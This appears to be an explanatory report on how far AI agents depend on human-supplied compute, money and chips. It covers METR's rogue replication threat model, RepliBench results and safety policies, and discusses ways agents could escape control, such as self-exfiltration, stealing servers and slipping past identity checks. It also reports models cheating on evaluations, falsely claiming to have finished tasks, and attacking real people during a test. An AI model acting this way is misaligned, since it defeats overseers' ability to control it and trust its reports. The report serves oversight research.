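# Will AI systems keep depending on compute and infrastructure that people provide?

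## What AI systems depend on and who can withhold it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems depend on people for computer chips, electricity, money, accounts with online services, and the labour of building and repairing the machines. Anyone who provides one of these can in principle refuse it. This gives people a means of controlling AI that does not rely on developers having successfully trained a model to behave well.

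A supplier's threat to cut off an AI system works only while the system needs that supplier. If a cloud company closes the account of a system that already has a copy running on someone else's machines, it removes one copy and changes little. *Dependence* means needing an input that has no ready substitute. *Outside leverage* is the power to change what an AI system does, or whether it runs, by granting or withholding something it needs. People have a great deal of outside leverage over AI systems today. It is unclear how fast that leverage could decline as the systems become more capable, and the rate is unlikely to be the same for leverage that comes from controlling a computer file as for leverage that comes from controlling a chip factory.

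### Six inputs, from the easiest to copy to the hardest to make

The model itself is the easiest input to copy. It consists mainly of its *weights*, the numbers that training produces, and anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run it. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Developers supply the weights. Many keep the weights of their best models on servers they control and sell only access, while others release *open-weight models*, whose weights anyone may download and run.

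Running a model takes *inference compute*, the computation that produces its answers and actions. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and many smaller providers rent it out by the hour, and some individuals own a machine powerful enough to run a small model.

Renting compute requires money and accounts. Banks, card companies and cryptocurrency exchanges handle the money, while email providers, telephone companies and the hosts themselves open the accounts. Many of them run an *identity check*, which the financial industry calls know-your-customer (KYC). Software cannot copy a bank balance the way it copies a file, though it might earn, receive or steal money.

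*Training compute*, the computation used to make a model, is much harder to get, because training a leading model takes many thousands of connected chips running for weeks or months. Few companies have clusters of that size. An existing model can keep running without training compute, which a person or an AI system needs only to produce a better model.

AI systems also depend on electricity and repairs. Utilities supply most of the power, though some data centres generate part of their own. The operators' technicians replace the drives, fans and power supplies that fail.

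Finally, AI systems depend on chips and the industry that makes them. Nvidia designs the most widely used AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them with lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. ASML has no competitor for the most advanced of these machines, and it buys lenses, lasers and thousands of other parts from specialised firms. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra uses the term *self-sufficient AI* for AI systems and machines that could do all of this, maintaining themselves and growing in number without human labour.

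Withholding an input can take anywhere from seconds to years to affect an AI system, and the delay depends little on how hard the input is to replace. A server stops at once without electricity, and a host can suspend an account in minutes. An embargo on new chips would leave every installed chip running until it wears out, which may take years. AI systems are further from replacing the chip industry than any other input, but withholding new chips would slow a system's growth long before it threatened the system's survival.

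In ordinary use, a company buys the compute and infrastructure that an AI system runs on, so a supplier who wants the system to behave differently puts pressure on that company. An *agent* is a model connected to tools and software that let it take many actions in pursuit of a task, which may include renting a server or making a payment. A *rogue agent*, one that no person or organisation controls, would deal with suppliers directly, so they would have no company to pressure.

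### How dependence becomes power

The standard account of why needing something gives another party power comes from sociology. *Power-Dependence Relations* (Emerson, 1962) argues that power is a property of a relation, and that one party's power rests on the other's dependence. Someone who dominates one acquaintance may defer to another, so saying that X has power is empty unless we specify over whom. Emerson therefore objected to ranking people by how powerful they are, as if power were a possession.

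He made the dependence of one party on another turn on two variables. It rises with the party's "motivational investment" in goals that the other can help or hinder, and it falls with the availability of those goals elsewhere. The cost of using the alternatives counts too: an employee with another job offer a long commute away is less free than one with an offer next door. Emerson committed himself only to the directions of these effects and left their exact joint form to be found by experiment. He defined the power of A over B as the amount of resistance on B's part that A could potentially overcome. Writing P for power and D for dependence, he then had a pair of equations:

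Pab = Dba  
Pba = Dab

A's power over B (Pab) equals B's dependence on A, and B's power over A (Pba) equals A's dependence on B. A's *power advantage* is Pab minus Pba. Power here means potential, so a host that has never suspended a customer may still have great power over its customers. Two parties with equal power still have power over each other. *Resource Dependence Theory* (Davis and Cobb, 2009) gives the example of General Motors and Fisher Body. General Motors could not readily get car bodies in volume elsewhere, and Fisher had no other buyer of comparable size, so each could do the other serious harm.

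"Motivational investment" is awkward to attribute to software. *The External Control of Organizations* (Pfeffer and Salancik, 1978) avoids this difficulty by adapting Emerson's theory to explain what makes one organisation dependent on another. University lecture notes by Jaquette, *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson's Theory of Power*, list the book's three factors: how important the resource is, how much discretion the supplier has over who gets it, and how few alternatives there are. The last factor depends on concentration, meaning how few suppliers control the resource.

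Importance has two parts. *Magnitude* is the share of an organisation's inputs or outputs that the exchange accounts for. In Jaquette's example, steel makes up a larger share of Toyota's inputs than of Dell's. *Criticality* depends on whether the organisation can keep functioning without the resource. Nienhüser (2008) points out in *Resource Dependence Theory* that a resource can be critical even if it makes up a tiny part of total costs. We can apply this test to an AI system without deciding what the system wants, by checking what stops working when the input is gone.

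The theory has a mixed record of predicting how companies behave. Nienhüser judged it well confirmed. Davis and Cobb were more guarded, because the original tests on mergers and shared board members compared whole industries, and a pattern that holds across industries need not hold for the firms inside them. *More than a Metaphor* (Wry, Cobb and Aldrich, 2013) reviewed every study in 29 leading journals that cited Pfeffer and Salancik's book between 1978 and 2011, and found that the great majority mentioned it only in passing. It also found that the hypotheses scholars drew from the book about mergers, alliances and boards had largely held up. These works study people and organisations, so applying their ideas to software is an analogy. The analogy is fairly safe if it is used only to work out who could put pressure on whom, because that part of the theory rests on definitions and not on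 the disputed findings about mergers.

### An agent on rented servers

Suppose an agent sells translations online, runs on a server rented from one host, and pays the rent from its earnings. The server is critical because the agent stops without it, and the rent is also most of the agent's spending. The payment account costs almost nothing but is nearly as critical, because if it closes, the agent can't pay the next month's rent.

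The host has more discretion than the electricity company to cut off the agent. The host's terms of service probably allow it to suspend a customer, and it can do so without disturbing anyone else. Jaquette's example of a supplier with little discretion is an electricity company, which cannot simply refuse to sell. In this case, the electricity company could not single out the agent even if the law allowed it, because it supplies the whole building. It therefore has almost no leverage over this particular agent, even though electricity is as critical as any input on the list.

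The number of hosts that can run a model depends on the hardware it needs. A model that runs on common hardware can use any of hundreds of hosts, but one that needs a rack of the newest chips may have only a few to choose from. Emerson's point about costs also applies, because changing hosts means copying the files, opening a new account, perhaps passing an identity check, and losing customers while the service is down.

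The same equations apply to the host's dependence on the agent. The host depends on the agent only for the rent on one server, a trivial sum to a large company, so it has a large power advantage. If rent from agents grew into a big part of its income, the two sides would depend on each other more like General Motors and Fisher Body did, and the host would think harder about what a refusal would cost it.

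### Three ways out

Emerson held that an unequal relationship can become more balanced in only four ways. The weaker party can need less or find alternatives, and the stronger party can need more or lose its alternatives. An AI agent could need less by switching to a smaller model that runs on a cheaper machine, but it would still need a machine. It has three ways to stop depending on a given supplier altogether.

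One option is to find another supplier. Davis and Cobb call this the obvious remedy for reliance on a single source and note that manufacturers do it routinely. It works badly when the resource is specialised. The textbook chapter *How Do Organizations Manage Their Relations with Other Organizations?* observes that General Motors could not easily have cultivated rivals to its supplier Fisher. An AI agent would also have to act before its host suspends it, because afterwards it would have no compute with which to look for another host. If it has already paid for a second copy elsewhere, that copy can keep running.

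An AI system could also take the input without permission, by using stolen passwords or breaking into a server. When a system copies its own weights to a place its developer does not control, this is called *self-exfiltration*. Theories of exchange largely leave out theft, which removes the supplier's choice about whether to provide the input but not the system's need for it. A system that breaks into a server still needs that server, and the owner can still switch it off, but the owner's leverage depends on detecting the intrusion.

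The remaining option is to produce the input. Companies do this when they buy their suppliers, which Pfeffer and Salancik saw as a way to extend control over exchanges vital to a company's operation. For an AI system, the difficulty varies enormously by input. Copying weights is a form of production and takes almost no resources. Generating electricity takes solar panels or turbines, which someone has to make and repair, so the dependence moves one step back along the supply chain but does not end. Making chips would take the whole semiconductor industry.

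An AI system achieves *autonomous replication* when it obtains compute, whether by renting or stealing it, and gets working copies of itself running without human help.

Suppliers lose their leverage over some inputs once they have handed them over. Blau (1964), in *Exchange And Power In Social Life*, traced power to benefits that one side supplies repeatedly without receiving an adequate return. Rent is due every month and electricity must be supplied continuously, but model weights change hands only once, so a developer that has released them has no later delivery to withhold.

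### Needing people without being bound by any of them

An AI agent that can rent a server from any of a thousand hosts still needs people, but no single host can make it accept conditions. In Emerson's terms, the agent needs a server as much as ever, but its dependence on each host is only about as great as the cost of switching to another. Emerson thought that "generalized power", meaning power apart from specific relations, was probably a meaningless notion if taken literally. Talk of humanity's power over AI has the same problem, because competing firms rent out the servers, not humanity as a whole.

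AI systems could need human labour for a long time even if nobody is in a position to stop a given agent, so evidence for either claim is not evidence against the other. The first claim is about the chip industry, the power grid and the people who work in them. The second is about whether any identifiable party can recognise the agent, is free to refuse it, and controls something it cannot get elsewhere.

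When a customer needs a service but not any particular seller, sellers can gain leverage by acting together. Emerson treated coalitions as the way weak parties deny a strong one its alternatives, and Jaquette gives the example of two badly paid workers who bargain as one. If a thousand hosts all refused the same customer, they would have as much power over it as a single host with no rivals. They would need a shared way to recognise that customer and a reason to keep refusing, both of which a law could provide. Without such a reason, a lone host could go on selling and collect all the customer's business.

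ASML, at the far end of the supply chain, could refuse to sell without needing a coalition, because it has no competitors in its market. Its refusal would affect chipmakers and everyone who buys from them, so it could slow the whole field but could not stop a single agent running on one server.

### Capability and propensity

*Capability* is what a system can do if it tries, and *propensity* is whether it tries without being told to. An agent may be able to rent a second server but never do so unless its task calls for it. Nienhüser makes a related criticism of Pfeffer and Salancik, who describe many ways an organisation might comply with pressure or evade it but do not derive when it will use each. An analysis of dependence likewise shows how a system could stop depending on a provider, but not whether it would.

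Capability and propensity require different evidence. When researchers instruct a model to copy itself to another machine and it succeeds, they learn about its capability but very little about its propensity. When an agent working on an unrelated task breaks into a server that nobody mentioned, that is evidence of both, though a single episode cannot show how often it would happen again. People can also lose leverage over a system that has no such propensity, because a person can supply the intention. Someone who instructs an agent to earn money for its own running costs and survive has given it a reason to look for alternatives to the resources people could withhold, and may later lose control of it.

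### Four questions for each case

Experiments, incidents and policies in this area differ so much that their results are hard to compare directly, but the same four questions apply to all of them.

1. Which input was at stake? A copied file and a rented server say nothing about chips.
2. Who could have withheld it? The answer has to name a party that knew, or could have found out, what it was supplying and was free to refuse.
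3. What did the system do by itself? This includes whether it had instructions to do it.
4. What did people supply for it? Passwords, a funded account, a machine with the right software already installed or a deliberately weakened target can each stand in for a step that the system might have failed.

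## METR's 2024 argument that little stands in the way of self-replicating agents

In 2023, ARC Evals ran the first systematic tests of whether AI agents could obtain compute and copy themselves. ARC Evals was the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center and later became a separate organisation, METR. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues called the ability they tested for *autonomous replication and adaptation* (ARA). A system has ARA to the extent that it can, by itself, make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime; turn money or other resources into more computing power; install its weights and supporting software on new machines and improve itself; and notice when a strategy is failing and try another.

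The definition does not require a system to be able to copy its weights off its developer's servers. Kinniment and colleagues wanted a threshold that would still be useful if someone had leaked or stolen the weights, since that person could give the model its own weights and train it further. They cared about the threshold because the harm from a system is much harder to bound once it can spread. An evaluator would have to consider what thousands or millions of copies could do if they ran for years.

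### What the 2023 agents could do

The team built four agents from two versions of GPT-4 and one of Anthropic's Claude, connecting each model to software that ran its commands on a virtual machine. Each agent attempted twelve tasks. The easiest was to find a password in a file system. Harder tasks included setting up a Bitcoin wallet and installing GPT-J, a small open-weight model, on a rented Amazon server. The hardest were to obtain a real student's university password with a fraudulent email (the student had agreed to take part) and to retrain a small model to handle longer texts.

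All twelve tasks were meant to be easier than ARA, so failing them was good evidence that an agent lacked it, but passing them all would have been only weak evidence that an agent had it. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. In the email task, one GPT-4 agent took more than a hundred actions. It researched the wrong person, someone with the same name as the student, and built an unconvincing copy of the university's login page. It then tried to open accounts with two web hosts, but a security check deterred it at the first, and it got stuck clicking the wrong part of the page at the second. In another task, a Claude agent had to make sure that the program running it would always restart after a failure. It tested its work by issuing a command to kill that program, which would have stopped the agent itself if the program on the machine had not been a dummy.

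People supplied a great deal in these tests. The agents received an Amazon account, a telephone service account, an email address and a debit card for the tasks that required them. Overseers also rewrote the models' refusals, because the tests were meant to measure capability rather than propensity. They did this ten times in the email task, for about 6 percent of the agent's actions. OpenAI and Anthropic ran the models on their own servers and could have ended any run by not answering the agent's next request.

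Kinniment and colleagues concluded that the agents were far from capable of ARA but did not extend that conclusion to their successors. Better supporting software could make agents more capable, and so could further training, even for another purpose. The release version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained further to be helpful and harmless, completed three more tasks than an earlier version. The researchers thought the tests gave no good assurance about models built with about a hundred times more effective compute unless developers repeated the tests during training.

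### From a test to a threat model

In November 2024 METR published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, which turned the list of abilities into an account of how events might unfold. In this account, a model's weights get out, agents running on them earn money and obtain compute, their number grows, and they resist attempts to shut them down. METR saw no decisive barrier to this sequence. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) credit METR with establishing agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat.

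A model's weights could leave its developer's control if the developer releases them, someone steals them, or the model copies itself elsewhere. Release or theft could happen even if the model had no tendency to copy itself.

From then on the agents depend on income. If a *GPU*, the kind of processor that runs most AI models, rents for a dollar an hour, then an agent needs to earn a dollar for every GPU-hour it uses to keep running. Anything above that can pay for another copy. The agents could earn the money legally or through crime. Crime has an advantage for software without a legal identity because it doesn't require a contract.

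As the agents multiply, they become harder to stop because people have to act in more places. As Air and colleagues put it, an agent that spreads by itself cannot be contained at a single point. To stop them all, the authorities would have to find every copy or cut off something that all the copies need and cannot replace.

METR's claim that there is no decisive barrier means only that it looked for an obstacle that would stop such agents outright and did not find one. An agent could still fail at any of the four steps. If each step had an independent 80 percent chance of success, an agent would complete all four only about 41 percent of the time. METR also assumes agents that are competent at every step, which those of 2023 were not.

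### Can sellers of compute stop them?

Many of the objections had already come up in May 2024, when *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (Segerie, 2024) drew a long debate on the forums LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. Segerie argued that the AI safety community was neglecting the danger. He thought the world was approaching a point of no return, saw open-weight models as a severe threat and wanted a nonproliferation treaty.

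One critic thought that it would be hard to prevent such agents from committing crimes but relatively easy to stop them from buying compute, and that they would become more visible the more work they did. A co-author of the 2023 report disagreed, saying that there were untracked GPUs all over the world, in gaming computers as well as data centres, and that many sellers asked buyers almost nothing about themselves. The co-author added that agents with money could also buy through intermediaries, and that if some countries tightened their rules, others might keep theirs loose to attract business. Another participant said they had rented three machines the week before, each with eight Nvidia H100 data-centre GPUs, without passing any identity check.

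That last report shows that such sellers existed, but the buyer was presumably an ordinary customer whom nobody had reason to refuse. The critic was imagining a world in which people had noticed rogue agents and decided to act against them. Neither side had evidence about whether sellers in that world would all refuse to sell to the agents, which is the coalition problem again.

Another objection was that companies would use the same AI models to sell the same services, and competition would push prices down towards the cost of the compute. An agent that paid the market rate for its server would then have no money left to expand. This is a serious difficulty for an agent that earns its money legitimately, but a much smaller one for an agent that relies on fraud, and it doesn't affect an agent that steals its compute.

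### Fitting a large model onto rented machines

A leading model may be too big for any single machine that an agent could rent. A machine with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory. One participant guessed that a future model's weights might take up 5 terabytes even after compression, which would fill eight such machines. Each machine would have to hold some of the model's layers and pass its results to the next over an ordinary network connection. It was unclear whether that connection would be fast enough.

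The co-author of the 2023 report worked through a larger case, with 10 trillion weights stored at one byte each and spread over 20 machines. For every *token*, the word fragment that a model reads or writes, a machine would pass on a list of 32,768 numbers, or about 32 kilobytes. A connection that carries one gigabyte a second could therefore handle

1,000,000,000 / 32,768 ≈ 30,000 tokens per second,

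which the estimate halved to 15,000 to allow for inefficiency. If the model used a quarter of its weights for each token, and each weight in use took two operations, every machine would perform

(2 × 10,000,000,000,000) / (4 × 20) = 250 billion operations per token.

At 15,000 tokens a second, this comes to 3.75 quadrillion operations a second, or 20 to 25 percent of what eight H100s can do. The co-author called the result borderline but thought it would probably work. He or she warned that a different model design or a less reliable connection could make the limit severe.

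So a large model's size probably does not prevent an agent from running it on rented hardware, but it does make the agent easier to stop. A chain of twenty machines has 160 GPUs, which at a dollar per GPU-hour cost $160 an hour, or about $1.4 million a year. The chain could spread that cost by serving many agents at once. But it would halt whenever one machine dropped out, so if several hosts supplied the machines, any one of them could interrupt all the agents until they found a replacement. A model small enough for one machine has neither problem, and in a 2026 round of the debate, participants pointed out that smaller models already ran on any computer with a decent graphics card.

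### Surviving is easier than keeping up

The co-author conceded to the critics that the world could probably shut rogue agents out of most of the GPU supply, and that the agents' position would worsen as manufacturers and sellers handled new chips with more care. The co-author did not claim that the agents could get even 5 percent of all GPUs, or that the skills in question would let them take over or do significant damage. The remaining claim was that agents of roughly human ability might be difficult to shut down completely, even if the world made a concerted effort. The co-author compared such agents to insurgent groups and hacker networks, which have often outlasted very expensive campaigns against them.

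The two sides therefore disagreed less than they seemed to. Limiting how many GPUs rogue agents can get takes cooperation from most large suppliers, while eliminating the agents takes cooperation from nearly all suppliers, including the smallest and least scrupulous. In the 2026 discussion, a sceptic forecast that rogue agents would never hold more than 1 percent of the compute used for running AI models, but 1 percent would be enough for them to persist.

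The critic's main objection was that rogue agents would not matter much even if they persisted. They would have to operate on the margins of society and avoid detection, while well-funded laboratories improved their own models with far more compute. To stay relevant, the agents would need to improve as fast as the laboratories' models. Companies would also be deploying millions of other models on sensitive work, and any of those with harmful aims would start in a much better position to pursue them.

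Supporters of the threat model replied that agents good at hacking might steal the laboratories' progress and so would not need to match it. They added that governments might one day want to slow AI development, and agents outside their control would then keep going. One participant guessed that powerful rogue systems would make a serious slowdown effort 20 percent less likely to work. The critic answered that a world able to coordinate on a slowdown could also throttle rogue agents. The reply was that cutting them off completely might be harder than the slowdown itself.

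In terms of outside leverage, the critic's argument about scale is more convincing than the supporters'. Having to hide from its suppliers leaves an agent with less money, speed and reach, a disadvantage the laboratories don't have. The supporters' point about a slowdown is harder to dismiss, because the laboratories' lead makes rogue agents look unimportant, and that lead lasts only while the laboratories keep advancing.

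### Why METR did not expect it soon

When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, in late 2025, it still treated rogue replication as one of two key threat models, along with AI that speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold. It judged both unlikely within the next six months, and based its judgment about replication on how unreliable agents still were.

The evaluation measured the model's *50% time horizon*, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It came to about 2 hours 42 minutes, with a plausible range from 75 minutes to almost 6 hours. A deliberately aggressive projection of the trend reached 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and METR expected most reasonable projections to stay below 20 hours. An agent at that level would still fail more than half of its longest software tasks. Agents also did worse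 in messy settings than on benchmarks. Some that could solve hour-long programming problems made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. An agent would need to be far more dependable than that to keep its servers while fraud teams and the police were looking for it.

In making this judgement, METR assumed that the trend would not break suddenly and relied on statements from OpenAI about the model's training that METR had not verified. The judgement covered only six months, which have since passed, so it does not apply to the models of late 2026.

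### Replication in company safety policies

A developer that keeps its weights secure can stop the chain at its first step, so it matters what would make a developer hold a model back or guard it more closely. Progress toward self-replication used to be one such trigger. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company will apply as its models improve. The first version, from September 2023, defined a series of AI Safety Levels and classed a model capable of various precursors to autonomous replication as ASL-3, the level that required stronger security.

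Air and colleagues say that in version 2.0, of October 2024, replication became a "checkpoint" that did not by itself require ASL-3 safeguards. The checkpoint in the policy itself is slightly different. It is the ability to carry out a wide range of software engineering tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Autonomous replication appears in brackets, as an example of other capabilities that might deserve similar attention. Anthropic promised to test for the checkpoint and aimed to have ASL-3 security in place, or nearly so, by the time a model reached it. The practical difference from the first version was therefore smaller than the word "checkpoint" suggests, though this aim was weaker than a requirement.

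At the time, a critic in the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* complained that the company had substantially changed the ASL-3 threshold without explaining why. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* adds that the old policy referred to containment, which was supposed to cover both a model copying itself out and a thief stealing the weights, while the new one referred only to security.

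Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and made a safety roadmap and regular risk reports central to the policy. According to Air and colleagues, it dropped replication from the ASL-3 capability thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, has the same main headings. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework similarly moved replication from the "tracked" capabilities to a research category, so Air and colleagues no longer count it as a capability that can block a release. After such a change, a company can still study the capability, but a worrying result no longer commits it to any particular action.

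### Which of the assumptions researchers have tested

Researchers have tested the technical steps more thoroughly than the social ones. RepliBench, a set of tests from 2025, scored many of the component skills separately. In May 2026, Air and colleagues tested several of them in combination. Agents broke into servers and installed working copies of a model, and some of the copies went on to do the same. The servers had deliberate, easy weaknesses and no other defences. The experiment supports the assumption that an agent can set itself up on a new machine, but it does not show how often an agent would get into a well-protected one.

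The experiment did not test whether agents can earn more than their compute costs, because the agents took the machines without paying for them. It also had no host, bank or police force trying to find and remove the copies. METR's argument depends most heavily on whether copies can survive such efforts, and that depends on how suppliers and governments behave as well as on what the agents can do.

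## RepliBench and the UK institute's measurements of replication skills

The agents of 2023 failed most of their twelve tasks, which made it hard to tell which parts of replication would hold up better models for longest. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation that tests leading AI models, built a larger set of tests to find out. Black, Stickland and colleagues, in *RepliBench* (2025), describe 20 families of tasks, with 86 tasks in all. (AISI's website gives the number of families as 201, apparently because a footnote mark ran into the 20.)

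### Four domains

RepliBench adapts fault tree analysis, which engineers use to trace an accident back to the combinations of smaller events that could cause it. The researchers started with an agent that replicates across the internet, worked out what abilities it would need, and broke those down into skills small enough to test. This gave them four domains. The last column of the table adds who could stop a real agent at each point, which the benchmark does not cover.

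| Domain | What the agent has to do | Example task | Who could stop a real agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining resources | Get money or compute | Open an Amazon cloud account, including simulated email and text-message verification | Banks, exchanges and hosts |
| Obtaining weights | Copy a model's weights out of a controlled environment | Send weights to another server despite defences such as encryption | The developer |
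| Replicating onto compute | Set up a working copy on a new machine | Install copies across a network, each able to do the same in turn | The machine's owner or host |
| Persistence | Keep its machines and stay out of human control | Build a system for sending commands to a network of machines | Hosts, owners and the police |

These domains describe an agent that takes its weights with it. An agent could instead copy only its supporting software to new machines and keep sending requests to the developer's servers. It would not need to get the weights out, but the developer could stop every copy by closing the accounts the copies used.

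AISI ran the tests in an isolated environment and, where possible, simulated outside services such as payment processors and cloud providers. It also told the models what to do, so the results measure capability rather than propensity.

### Ten tries at every task

The main results use a measure called *pass@10*, the chance that a model succeeds at least once in ten tries. If a model has probability p of succeeding on one try, and the tries are independent, then

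pass@10 = 1 − (1 − p)^10.

If a model succeeds on 10 percent of its tries, the chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent, so its pass@10 is 65 percent. A pass@10 of 50 percent requires a success rate of only 6.7 percent per try.

Allowing ten tries overstates an agent's ability more when a failure would prevent further attempts. An agent that gets a sign-up form wrong can usually start again or go to another host, so ten tries may be realistic. An agent that sets off an alarm while copying weights off its developer's servers probably won't get nine more tries. A lenient measure still makes sense for a safety test, because a model that fails even with ten tries is very unlikely to succeed with one.

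### What the models could do in April 2025

The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 percent pass@10 on 15 of the 20 task families. Many tasks came in easier and harder variants, and on the hardest variants it passed that mark in 9 families. The paper's abstract says the researchers tested five models. AISI's post introducing *RepliBench* says seven and charts the five that did best, so the paper probably left out the two weakest. The post also gives the number of tasks as 65 in one place and 86 in another.

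Models did best where they had a well-defined interface. They could navigate a compute provider's website, rent a server of a suitable size and handle cryptocurrency transactions. They could also write programs that spread by themselves and get weights out past simple security. They had some success persuading simulated people to give them money, but they struggled to get past more realistic defences around the weights and to set up agents that would keep running without help.

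Every model failed the identity check. The task was to produce a photograph of a fabricated identity card and a matching selfie that would both pass a simple checking system. Models often drew a crude card with a few lines of image-editing code, and sometimes used an image generator for all or part of it. AISI concluded that agents would face significant barriers to accessing the traditional financial system unless a person helped them.

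The institute expected these scores to improve substantially because better image generators had come out after it ran the tests. Much of the failure therefore came from the image generators available in early 2025. A bank can make its check harder than the simulated one, such as by comparing the card with official records. A convincing picture would not get an agent past that check, though a real identity lent by a person would.

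### Failures that were not failures of skill

Some models said they had finished a task without having taken any action. Others noticed that they were in a simulation and refused to go on, or skipped a part of the task that seemed ethically dubious. A low score can therefore understate what a model could do if someone trained it not to refuse. In 2023, Kinniment and colleagues dealt with refusals by rewriting them by hand.

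A model might also fail on purpose, which evaluators call *sandbagging*. AISI used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests, not all of them about replication, and found none in which a model reasoned about doing badly on purpose. In a few cases, models noticed they were being tested and behaved differently. The monitor could only catch intentions that a model wrote down, so its results are fairly weak evidence against sandbagging.

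Cheating, by contrast, makes scores overstate a model's skill. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reported that in July 2026 AISI ran five leading models through 475 test runs each and caught all five cheating. Some looked up answers online, and some probed the evaluation software. Those were cybersecurity tests, but a model could take similar shortcuts in a replication task.

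### From under 5 percent to over 60 percent

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, tracked 11 of the 20 evaluations over time. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time.

These figures are average success rates over ten attempts, while the April results are pass@10 scores, so the two can't be compared. The average success rate is a much stricter measure. A model that succeeds on 60 percent of its attempts at a task has a pass@10 score of 99.99 percent.

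An average can also hide a skill that a model lacks completely. A model that scores 66 percent on ten evaluations and zero on an eleventh averages 60 percent, but it cannot replicate if the eleventh tests a necessary step. AISI found that in the third quarter of 2025, the five best models were strongest at obtaining compute and money, and weakest at copying themselves onto new machines and staying there.

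This pattern offers limited reassurance about outside leverage. Models did best at obtaining compute and money, the stage where a real supplier can refuse an agent, but they did so in a simulation where no supplier was trying to identify and refuse agents. They were weaker at setting up a working copy on a machine the agent already has, which is mostly software engineering and needs nobody's consent. Models have been getting better at software engineering quickly, so suppliers should not count on that weakness to protect them.

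AISI thought 2025 models were unlikely to replicate under real-world conditions. It described its tests as simplified versions of the real actions and had seen no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate.

### How old the evidence is

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of independent experts and published a few months later, in February, took a similar view. According to the report, models could not reliably complete key steps of replication, such as passing the identity checks required for access to cloud computing. In one laboratory study it cited, a model copied what it had been told were its own weights to a new server, but the experts judged that such demonstrations were still far from robust persistence. An AI system that escaped human control would have to combine several abilities in sequence, over long periods and in the real world, which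 the experts considered beyond current systems.

The replication scores in the report came from RepliBench and were already old, covering Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, from May 2024. AISI listed no newer RepliBench results among its posts up to late October 2026, so the figures from the third quarter of 2025 appear to be the latest it has published. People outside the institute can't tell from these figures whether the models of late 2026 still fail the identity check. They may now pass it, given what AISI expected of better image generators.

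### What a failed task rules out

AISI designed RepliBench to support an "inability" *safety case*. A safety case is a structured argument that an AI system is safe in a given setting, and an inability case argues that the system is safe because it cannot do the harmful thing at all. AISI reasoned that, "under the model we are considering", a system that can't do all of the tasks likely can't replicate.

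Failing a task rules out replication only if there is no way around the task. An agent built on an open-weight model doesn't need to get weights past anyone's security. Some server hosts don't check identity, and an agent that breaks into a server bypasses the check. Failing the identity check is therefore good evidence that an agent can't open an ordinary bank account, but much weaker evidence that it can't get compute.

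Every replicating agent needs the skills in the other two domains, because it has to get a copy running on some machine and keep it running. The models of 2025 were weakest in these two domains, which supports AISI's negative conclusion better than the more striking failure on identity cards does.

### Why passing every part would not be enough

Suppose a model scores exactly 50 percent pass@10 on one essential task in each domain. Its chance of success on a single try is 6.7 percent for each task. If it gets one try at each, its chance of completing all four is

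0.067^4 ≈ 0.00002,

or about 1 in 50,000. If it gets ten tries at each, the chance is 0.5^4, or 1 in 16. The model's skill is the same in both cases, but it is about three thousand times more likely to succeed when nobody stops it after a failure.

Suppliers have some control over how many attempts an agent gets. A host that bars an applicant after one failed identity check limits the agent to one attempt at that host. If ten hosts do this without telling each other whom they have barred, the agent still gets ten attempts.

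The calculation treats the four tasks as independent, but real ones would not be. In RepliBench, each task starts from a set-up that the researchers prepared. An agent working through the whole chain would start each step from the results of the previous one, including any mistakes, and a badly configured server might not cause trouble until days later. On the other hand, a model that is good at noticing and repairing its mistakes will tend to be good at it in every domain, so its chance of finishing the chain could be well above the product of the separate scores.

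AISI's hacking tests give some idea of how quickly AI agents can progress from completing separate steps to completing a whole task. The tests use *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that an agent has to attack in many stages. In the report of December 2025, success rates were still low on the second and third of the nine stages of one range. A year later, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), two OpenAI models got through a different, hardened range in every run they completed. No security staff were defending it, and a configuration error gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended. The two ranges also differ too much for a direct comparison. Still, the results give reason to doubt that the difficulty of long chains of steps will be a lasting barrier to replication. Air and colleagues' experiment of May 2026 had already combined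 several of the steps in replication, though on deliberately weak servers.

### Simulated suppliers and real ones

A simulated cloud provider can be easier to deal with than a real one. Real providers have fraud teams and can suspend an account weeks after it opens, when they notice odd payments or receive complaints. Simulated people may also hand over money more readily than real people.

In other respects, replication would be easier in the real world than in tests. An agent in a test has to get past the one provider that the researchers built, whereas a real agent could look for the host with the loosest checks on customers or pay someone to open an account. Tests also limit how much computation an agent may use, whereas a rogue agent could use as much as it could afford. AISI found in 2026 that raising the limit in tests changed how capable models appeared.

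A model's behaviour is also hard to interpret once it has noticed that it is in a simulation. If it refuses a task for that reason, it may or may not refuse in reality, and if it goes ahead, it may have done so only because it thought nobody could be hurt. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied a case in which an Anthropic model attempted an attack on real people during an AISI test. When they recreated the situation, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. They therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence, even when the model's reasoning mentions that the setting is simulated.

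## The 2026 experiment in which models copied themselves to new machines

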